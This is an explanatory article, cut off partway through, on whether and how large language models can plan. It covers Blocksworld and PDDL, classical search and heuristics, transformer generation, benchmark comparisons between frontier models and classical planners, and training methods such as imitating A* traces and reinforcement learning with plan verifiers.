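# Planning in large language models: how it can be added, what stays hidden, and what scaling alone cannot solve

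## What planning is and how a language model produces text

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A delivery firm plans when it works out which truck collects which parcel and in what order. Researchers have written computer programs to solve such tasks since the 1960s. Engineers train large language models (LLMs), such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series, to predict text, without writing a planning procedure into them. Yet the strongest LLMs now solve about as many planning tasks as the best hand-built programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while the best hand-built program solved 234.

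### A task with three blocks

The most common example in the planning literature is Blocksworld, which consists of a table, some blocks, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World* that it has almost no practical use, but it is clear and simple. In *Planning with PDDL*, Ewing and Greenwald (2026) give their students at Brown University a version with three blocks. Block A starts on block B, while B and C stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A at the bottom, B on A, and C on B.

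A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Blocksworld, it includes which block sits on which, which blocks are clear (have nothing on top of them), and what the hand holds. An action turns one state into another. Blocksworld has four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting a block down on the table, stacking a block on another, and unstacking a block from another. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Picking up a block, for instance, requires an empty hand and a clear block on the table. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds, with every action's preconditions true when it is carried out.

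This one is easy to solve by hand. A has to end up at the bottom, so it must first come off B:

1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on A.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on B.

The order of the steps matters. After step 2, the hand could pick up C and stack it on B, which would immediately make one of the two goal facts true. But the hand would then have to take C off again before it could lift B onto A.

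A program needs the task in an exact notation. The standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits the description into two files. The domain file holds what all Blocksworld tasks share, including the actions. In the action for picking up a block, `?x` stands for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
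  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (holding ?x)))
```

The task file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (ontable b) (ontable c) (on a b)
       (clear a) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on b a) (on c b)))
```

Any fact missing from the starting state counts as false, so no line has to record that C is not on A. A small omission from an action's effects can make impossible moves legal. For example, Ewing and Greenwald's `pick-up` lacks the effect `(not (clear ?x))`, so a block in the hand still counts as clear, and their rules allow the hand to stack block B on itself. The Blocksworld domain in *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for writing PDDL from descriptions, includes this effect.

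The rule that takes one state to the next is short. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it for STRIPS, the simpler notation from 1971 on which PDDL builds. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true. An action $a$ has a set of preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, a set of facts $\mathrm{add}(a)$ that it makes true, and a set $\mathrm{del}(a)$ that it makes false. The action is possible in $s$ if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the state

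$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Unstacking A from B deletes "A is on B", "A is clear" and "the hand is empty", and adds "the hand holds A" and "B is clear". A state $s$ satisfies the goal $G$ if $G \subseteq s$. A small program called a verifier can therefore check whether a plan of a thousand steps is valid, no matter who or what produced it. The verifier applies the rule for each action in turn and tests whether the final state satisfies the goal.

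### Searching the states

Finding a plan is harder than checking one. A classical planner is a hand-built search program that accepts any PDDL task. In its simplest form, it begins at the starting state, works out which actions are possible, computes the state each would lead to, and continues from those states until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. In the three-block task, the only possible first actions are unstacking A and picking up C. The task has 22 states, including those in which the hand holds a block. A search that moves outward one step at a time goes through 18 of them before it reaches the states six steps away, which include the goal, so no plan is shorter than the one above.

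A computer can easily handle twenty-two states, but the number grows very quickly as blocks are added. Ignoring the hand, Helmert gives 13 possible arrangements for three blocks, 501 for five, 58,941,091 for ten and roughly 590 million billion for eighteen. A single tower of $n$ blocks can already stand in $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$ different orders, and the blocks can also form several towers. At a million arrangements per second, a computer would need more than 18,000 years to go through all those for eighteen blocks. Corrêa and colleagues tested models and planners on tasks with up to 477 blocks.

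A planner therefore has to leave almost all states unvisited. It decides where to look first with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and starts where the estimate is low. The original STRIPS planner counted the goal facts that were not yet true. This count goes wrong early in the three-block task. Suppose A is already on the table. Putting either B on A or C on B leaves one goal fact outstanding, so the two resulting states get the same estimate. But finishing the task takes two more actions from the state with B on A and six from the state with C on B.

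Delete relaxation gives a better estimate by solving an easier task, in which actions never make a fact false. In this task, "C is on B" can stay true even while the hand lifts B from underneath C. The shortest plan for the easier task takes two actions from the good state and three from the bad one, which is enough of a difference to guide the search correctly. But the estimate still understates the distance, which is actually six actions from the bad state. Helmert (2026) gives an example from the 8-puzzle, where numbered tiles slide in a three-by-three frame. The relaxed estimate is 7 moves, while the real solution takes 17. Computing even this estimate exactly is hard in general, so planners approximate it.

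The search's guarantees depend on how it uses the estimate. Silver (2025), in lectures at Princeton, compares two common methods. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate and tends to find some plan quickly. A* search adds the cost of the actions taken so far to the estimate. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns a plan with the lowest total cost.

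Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires one with the lowest total cost, which means a shortest plan when all actions cost the same. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an answer from GPT-4 that shows the difference. A yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. Four actions are enough: picking up the yellow block, putting it on the table, picking up the orange block and placing it on the red one. GPT-4's plan also moved the red block to the table first, which added two unnecessary actions, so the plan was valid but not optimal.

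Finding a shortest plan can be much harder than finding any plan that works, even when the two plans differ by only two actions. Every Blocksworld task can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes work proportional to the number of blocks. Finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of blocks. According to *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025), the best techniques for the two kinds of planning hardly overlap, and many tasks that are trivial for satisficing planners are out of reach for optimal ones. The 245 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved were satisficing tasks, so they are weak evidence about its ability to find shortest plans.

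### How a transformer produces text

A language model contains no search program of this kind. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the book's example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A simple program then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this loop produces a whole answer, whether it is a poem or a plan.

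The standard design for such a model is the transformer. It first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) writes a transformer with $L$ layers as one long composition, to be read from right to left:

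$$\mathrm{OUT} \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{FF}_L) \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{SA}_L) \circ \cdots \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{FF}_1) \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{SA}_1) \circ (\mathrm{WE} + \mathrm{PE})$$

Here WE and PE produce the vectors from tokens and positions, SA is attention, FF is the feedforward step, and id is the incoming vector, carried along unchanged. OUT turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities come from these scores. The numbers that pass between the layers are the model's activations, which differ from text to text. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the layers, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

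A forward pass is one trip through the model's stack of layers, and the number of layers is always the same. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input therefore makes the computation wider, because there are more positions to process, but never deeper. The model uses as many layers to produce the closing bracket of an action as it does to produce the name of the block on which the whole plan depends. It also uses as many layers per token for a task with 477 blocks as for a task with three.

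In the three-block task, the model receives the PDDL text and should begin its answer with `(unstack a b)`. To do so, it has to connect the goal, at the end of the prompt, with the fact that A is on B. Nothing in the design keeps a list of states or tests preconditions, and the loop never removes a token once it has added it. Any record of where the blocks are after step 4 has to be in the activations or in the text the model has already produced.

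Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of it becomes input for the passes that follow, so a conclusion from one pass is available to the next. Over $T$ tokens the information goes through $T$ passes in a row, and He and colleagues point out that a transformer has no other way to gain depth. In Blocksworld, a model can do some of a planner's search in this text. It can write that A is now on the table, try C on B, note that this traps B, and reject the move, all before it gives the first action of its answer. The length of the reasoning seems to follow the length of the task quite closely. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across Blocksworld tasks of widely varying size, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan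 when it succeeded.

### What "scaling" means

Arguments about whether scaling will enable language models to plan often conflate model size, data and training computation. Model size is the number of parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Data is the amount of training text, which for the same model was more than 15 trillion tokens. Training computation is the total calculation used to set the parameters. Jurafsky and Martin name these three as the main determinants of a model's performance, and in practice they rise together. Their textbook reports a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues that, for a given amount of training computation $C$, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow roughly as $\sqrt{C}$. With four times the computation, the best model is therefore about twice as large and trained on about twice as much text.

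Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, without changing its parameters. A developer can increase it by letting the model write longer reasoning, or by having it make many attempts and keeping one that a verifier accepts. Generating the 47 tokens per step uses test-time compute.

From here on, "scaling alone" means using a larger model, more data or more training computation without changing the method. It excludes test-time compute, a search program around the model, a verifier, and new kinds of training, such as those that produce reasoning models. The boundary is not exact, since training a model to reason also takes training computation. A new generation of models may also differ from the last in several of these ways at once, so better planning in the new generation is not by itself evidence about the effect of size. A larger model can have more layers, which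 make each pass deeper, but the depth is still the same for every task.

This leaves three questions about planning in language models. Can developers add planning to a system that predicts text, through training, search, or pairing it with a verifier or a classical planner? Can anyone see the planning, given that some of it may be in the written reasoning and some only in the activations? Which limits remain however large the model becomes? More computation eases the limits set by how much computation a problem needs, as with the eighteen blocks. It does not help with undecidable questions, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, because no single program can answer them correctly in every case.

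## How well language models plan when tested

For most of their history, language models planned badly. Researchers at Arizona State University built PlanBench in 2022 and have since tested successive generations of models on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks. The tasks are small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the scores up to September 2024. The best standard model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved about 35%.

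The scores were far lower on Mystery Blocksworld, which consists of the same 600 tasks with the names disguised. The disguise doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. But no standard model reached 5%, and GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 tasks when its prompt contained no worked example. Even when the researchers added instructions for translating the disguised names back into ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 10%. They concluded that standard models were retrieving approximate matches from their training text rather than working out plans.

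OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in preview in September 2024, did much better than earlier models. The preview version solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguised tasks had been public for two years and might have been in o1's training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new version with random strings for names. The preview version solved 37.3% of those tasks.

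The improvement did not carry over to larger tasks. On 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28 steps. When the researchers made 100 tasks impossible by adding a contradictory demand, the model correctly called 27 unsolvable but produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per ordinary task and cost $42 per hundred.

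### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had a more basic problem. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

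The solution is a short recipe that refers to itself. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

The models solved small towers, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and solved none beyond a certain size. Near that size, their written reasoning became shorter, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The Apple group concluded that the models had not developed general methods for solving planning tasks.

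In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test. Each move takes about ten tokens to write down, so 64,000 tokens can fit the twelve-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the thirteen-disk one (about 82,000). Some models stopped long before reaching that limit, writing that the pattern continued and that they were keeping the answer short. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

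The output limit explains a failure at thirteen disks but not one at eight, where the whole solution fits in about 2,600 tokens. In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than twelve disks and reported that with eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

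Accumulated small errors are a better explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets all $T$ tokens right with probability $p^T$. With $p = 0.9999$ and $T = 10{,}000$, that is about 37%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, roughly as expected if errors accumulate.

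The Apple group objected to explanations based on accumulating errors. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, which removes chance from the output, and the collapse remained. But a model's internal computation can be slightly unreliable even when its tokens aren't chosen at random, so this result is weak evidence against accumulating errors. The group also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. This is harder to explain, because with a fixed error rate per move, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both.

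In River Crossing, a second puzzle in the study, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple group mistakenly included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted models as failing them. The group later restricted its analysis to smaller cases, but models still failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. It reliably solved a case with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

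This also makes the Tower of Hanoi a limited test of planning. Someone who knows the solution procedure never has to search, because it determines every move. The puzzle mainly tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure hundreds of times without error. A planner needs that ability, but it also has to choose between actions when it has no procedure to follow.

### Testing the parts of planning separately

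*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight kinds of question that a classical planner has to answer as it works. It contains 1,040 questions across 13 domains. Of the models tested, o1-preview did best overall. It scored 89% on working out how an action changes the state and 80% on naming an action that brings the goal closer, but only 44% on listing every action that is possible in a given state and 12% on naming an action that can never become possible.

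These scores probably understate the models' ability. A list with one missing or extra action counted as completely wrong, and partial credit would have raised the 44% to 57%. o1-preview correctly identified the first impossible step in a faulty plan only 26% of the time, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one, which looks more like miscounting than a failure to understand the plan.

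The researchers also limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on listing possible actions, while DeepSeek V3, which does not write out long reasoning, scored 21%, so the limit may well have cut R1's reasoning short. The newest models in the test, OpenAI's GPT OSS models, had a limit of 4,000 tokens. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000 on a single task.

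### Frontier models against classical planners

That study, first released in November 2025 and later revised, used much harder tasks than PlanBench. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that models could not have seen them in training. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the verifier VAL checked its plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These were LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

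Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, followed by Scorpion Maidu with 234, Gemini 3 Pro with 233 and DecStar with 227. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. Of the older models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from April and August 2025, so most of the progress in OpenAI's models came within four months. The researchers think GPT-5's training for reasoning was probably responsible.

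The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. In the obfuscated version, the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

| Domain | The task | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
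| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with several robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles that collect samples and images | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
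| Total | | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more tasks. On the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. In both Childsnack and Spanner, once a model has found a routine for one sandwich or one nut, it can repeat the routine for the rest. In Sokoban, by contrast, the player can push a box but never pull it, so a careless push can make the task unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini was furthest behind in Rovers, where it solved 16 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

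The comparison also depends on the choice of planner, because classical planners have different strengths. In the Spanner domain, for example, DecStar solved 38 tasks and LAMA solved 15. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. With only one attempt per task, a difference of ten or so could also be partly luck. It is therefore fair to say that Gemini did about as well as the best planners, but a slight overstatement to say it did better.

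Even so, the models found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. A lift that carries passengers one at a time needs up to four actions for each (travel, board, travel, leave), so a plan that long could come from repeating a very simple routine for more than 430 passengers, though every step would still have to be correct. A general limit of a few hundred steps therefore does not explain the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

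The models need far more computing power than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors to run. A model's plan is also not guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and without VAL a user could not have told its invalid plans from the valid ones. For a task already written in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the sensible choice.

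### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Newly generated tasks rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model repeats a plan it has seen. But the eight domains are public, and training text may well contain good methods for solving them. Gemini's written reasoning in Blocksworld, for instance, often follows the textbook method of putting every block on the table first.

The obfuscated tasks make such knowledge harder to use, because nothing in the text mentions blocks or lifts. Every model scored lower on them. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 157 to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231, three tasks behind Scorpion Maidu, but it used many more reasoning tokens to reach that score.

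Despite the random names, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in its written reasoning from their structure alone. For example, a grid on which something pushes objects around is recognisable as Sokoban whatever the objects are called. Gemini could therefore still have used remembered methods in these four domains.

Gemini never identified the other four domains, and its results there are the best evidence against the memorisation objection. It solved 141 tasks in them with the normal names and 134 without, losing 4 in Childsnack and 1 each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. In the four domains it recognised, it also lost 7, going from 104 to 97. If solving tasks depended mainly on recognising the domain, Gemini should have lost many more in the domains it did not recognise.

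The objection still partly stands. Gemini may have recognised a domain without its output showing this. All eight domains also have familiar kinds of structure, such as carrying things between places, for which a model could have learned methods under other names. Newly invented domains unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test. But retrieving approximate matches, which could explain GPT-4's single solved task in 2024, no longer plausibly explains what the best models do.

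### Where the newest models still fail

There seem to be no published PDDL scores yet for Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Planning tests from late 2026 mostly use other kinds of tasks, often shown as pictures, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 models often fail them.

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on puzzles about how things are connected, enclosed or tangled. Five of the puzzles require planning. The model must rotate pipes until they all connect to a source, separate coloured cells with one continuous line, swap tiles into a given order, fence in a moving cat, or move the ends of ropes until none cross. After each move, the model sees a new picture and chooses its next move. Each puzzle has 300 versions, half easy and half hard.

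GPT-6 Astra was by far the best at planning, with an average of 49.8%. It solved 70.7% of the line puzzles but only 20.7% of the rope puzzles. Its score fell from 81.9% on the easy level, where people scored 99.9%, to 17.7% on the hard level.

Ge and colleagues stress that every model did worse at planning than at answering questions about similar pictures. GPT-6 Astra did so only on the hard level. On the easy level, it did slightly better at planning (81.9%) than at the questions (76.3%). Judging by its averages, it answered about 43% of the hard questions correctly, so the added difficulty hurt its planning far more than its understanding of the pictures.

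Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that rivalled the classical planners, averaged just 4.2% on MindTopo's planning tasks. The researchers sorted 175 of its failed planning attempts by main cause. Poor choices of action accounted for 41%, misread pictures for 24%, and wrong predictions of what a move would do for 21%. The causes varied a lot between puzzles. In the pipe puzzle, Gemini and a second model, InternVL3.5, mostly misread which way the pipes pointed. In the tile puzzle, they often followed the rules of the familiar sliding puzzle, where only a tile next to the gap can move, even though this version let any tile swap with the gap.

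Misread pictures make it hard to say how much of this is a planning problem. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to separate misreading from poor planning, built on railway puzzles from the video game Railbound. The model sees a board with some cars and an engine, and adds track so that every car reaches the engine in the right order. It has to submit the complete layout before anything moves. Then all the cars run at once, and a single collision or derailment means failure. After a failure, the model sees pictures of what went wrong and can submit a new layout, up to five times in all.

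On the 200 hardest puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%, and none of the other seven models got above 10%. On a separate set of 1,000 puzzles, most of them easier, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90.9% within five attempts and GPT-6 Astra 83.5%.

To find the cause of the failures, Li and colleagues studied GPT-6.1 Terra, a weaker model, on 180 of the easier set's puzzles:

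- It copied 97.2% of the boards without a mistake.
- When it received a finished layout as text, it correctly predicted the positions of all the cars at four later moments in 91.3% of cases.
- Only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. Replacing the picture with an exact description in text raised this to just 24.3%.

So GPT-6.1 Terra could read the board and predict what a given layout would do, but it rarely found a layout that worked. The main difficulty seems to be that the cars' routes affect each other. On puzzles that required similar, moderate effort from a search program, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 76% within five attempts when the routes shared at most two cells of track, and 4% when they shared more than twelve. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell only from 100% to 80% between the same two groups.

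After seeing pictures of a failed run, GPT-6.1 Terra removed the fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, but 132 of those 175 new layouts failed somewhere else. When each method had 40,000 tokens per puzzle, starting from scratch worked about as well as revising (40.6% against 39.1%).

The railway test is also stricter than the one that Gemini did so well on. The model may add only as many pieces of track as the shortest known solution needs, which makes the puzzles closer to optimal planning than to satisficing planning. The researchers chose the 200 hardest puzzles because their search program had to examine more than 100,000 possibilities to solve each one. A model could therefore score low on these puzzles and high on Childsnack. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the puzzles.

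Failures in longer practical work are harder to trace to planning, because long tasks can fail for many reasons. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of 77 long command-line tasks, more than any other model, but planning may not explain the failures. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gives a clearer example. GPT-6 Astra had to make a robot arm open a drawer and put a bowl in it. It opened the drawer first, which blocked the arm's way to the bowl. This is the same kind of mistake as putting block C on block B before B is in place.

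Such mistakes matter less when the model can recover from them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with examples in its prompt, completed 97.5% of one set of long robot tasks and 82.2% of a set of even longer tasks. When the researchers allowed up to ten times as many steps, its score on the longer tasks rose to 98.9%. In the railway puzzles, the model can't recover during a run, because the whole plan has to be right before the first car moves.

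## Training a model to look ahead and check its own plans

In the railway puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra could usually predict what a finished layout would do but rarely found one that worked. Finding a plan requires looking ahead, because an early action can be wrong for reasons that only appear many steps later. This may be difficult partly because developers train language models to predict each token in a text from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that a model can make these predictions almost perfectly without learning to look ahead.

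### The path-star graph

Their test uses a path-star graph, which has a central node and several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The goal is the node at the end of one arm. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the numbers of the centre and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the centre is node 5, with one arm that runs 12, 40, 7 and another that runs 31, 8, 22. If the goal is 22, the correct answer is 5, 31, 8, 22.

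The only hard token to predict in this answer is the 31 after 5. Node 5 has connections to both 12 and 31, and choosing correctly requires tracing the chain back from the goal, from 22 to 8 and from 8 to 31. To predict 8 after 31, the model can look up the connection that starts at 31 and copy its other end. It can predict 22 after 8 in the same way.

During training, the model is always given the correct path so far, so it can get every node except the first one after the centre by copying. Once it learns to copy, which happens early, it learns nothing about the goal from the later nodes. Only the first node still provides that signal, which Bachmann and Nagarajan argue is too weak. To get that node right, the model has to chain together as many lookups as the arm has steps, and one wrong lookup makes the result no better than a guess. With $c$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps,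 there are $c^l$ combinations, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five steps, and the model gets no signal when a combination is nearly right.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments fit this account. They trained transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs, but new numbering. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, no better than random guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements.

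Unlike the small errors that accumulate on the Tower of Hanoi, this mistake comes at the first choice. More training data doesn't help, because copying works however much data there is. Repeated attempts with a verifier would find the right arm after about $d$ tries on average, but a plan with ten such choices in a row, each among five options, would take almost ten million tries.

Two changes to the training helped. The first made the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. Each node then has only one possible predecessor, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. A transformer can therefore solve the task, and the obstacle was the order in which it had to write the answer. The second change replaced the earlier steps of the correct path with identical placeholder tokens, so the model could not copy them. On most graphs, the models then failed to fit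 even the training data. On some of the easier graphs they learned the task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that they were working backwards.

Reversing the answer only helps if someone knows in advance which direction is easy. Written reasoning is more flexible because the model can trace the path back from the goal before giving the answer in the required order. Blocksworld is structured like a path-star graph, with the table as the centre and the towers as arms. In tests by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. When the researchers rewrote the tasks as abstract graphs, without mentioning blocks or tables, it began to fail at around 90. The path-star result is therefore a limit on one way of training, not on transformers in general.

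### Imitating a search algorithm

A direct remedy is to put examples of look-ahead into the training text. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Each training text contained a task, a record of the steps A\* search took to solve it, and the shortest plan. In a maze, the line `create 0 1 c1 c2` means the search has found cell (0, 1), which is one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. A line beginning with `close` means the search has examined a cell.

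The model is still trained to predict the next token. This works better here because each token follows from the text before it by one small step of the algorithm, so the model never has to solve the whole problem in a single prediction.

On mazes, models trained on these records did better than larger models trained only on tasks and plans, even with a tenth as much training data. They reproduced records thousands of tokens long without a mistake for more than 90% of the test mazes. The benefit was smaller on Sokoban, where a model with 45 million parameters found a shortest plan for 90.8% of 200 new puzzles when trained with search records and 86.8% when trained without them.

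Lehnert and colleagues then trained the model on some of its own answers. The model generated 32 answers for each training puzzle, and a program kept the shortest one if it ended in a shortest plan and used fewer tokens than the original record. After three rounds, the model found shortest plans for 93.7% of the new puzzles, slightly more than the 92.2% found by a model 17 times its size trained only on plans. Its searches were also 26.8% shorter than those of the A* program it had first imitated. They still took more computation in total, because a transformer needs far more computation to write down a search step than A* needs to carry it out.

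The main weakness is that a search record can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the records in the study were already much longer than the texts used to train Meta's Llama 2. The method also needs a search program that can solve the training tasks. Google DeepMind has applied a similar idea to board games, with a model that writes out its search before choosing a move.

### Rewarding plans that pass a check

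Reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to supply the reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same task, a verifier checks the plan in each one, and the training program makes the successful answers more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with this kind of method.

One update on the three-block task shows how it works. A starts on B, and the goal is a tower with A at the bottom, then B, then C. Suppose the model writes four answers:

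- Answer 1 reasons that B must be on A before C moves, and gives the correct six-step plan. The verifier accepts it.
- Answer 2 puts A on the table, stacks C on B and then tries to pick up B. The verifier rejects it at step 5, because B is not clear.
- Answer 3 tries to pick up B while A is still on top of it. The verifier rejects it at step 1.
- Answer 4 considers stacking C on B, notes in its reasoning that this would trap B, drops the idea and gives the six-step plan. The verifier accepts it.

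The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. In a common version of the method, the program subtracts the average reward, here 0.5, so the accepted answers get a weight of +0.5 and the rejected ones get −0.5. It then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i),$$

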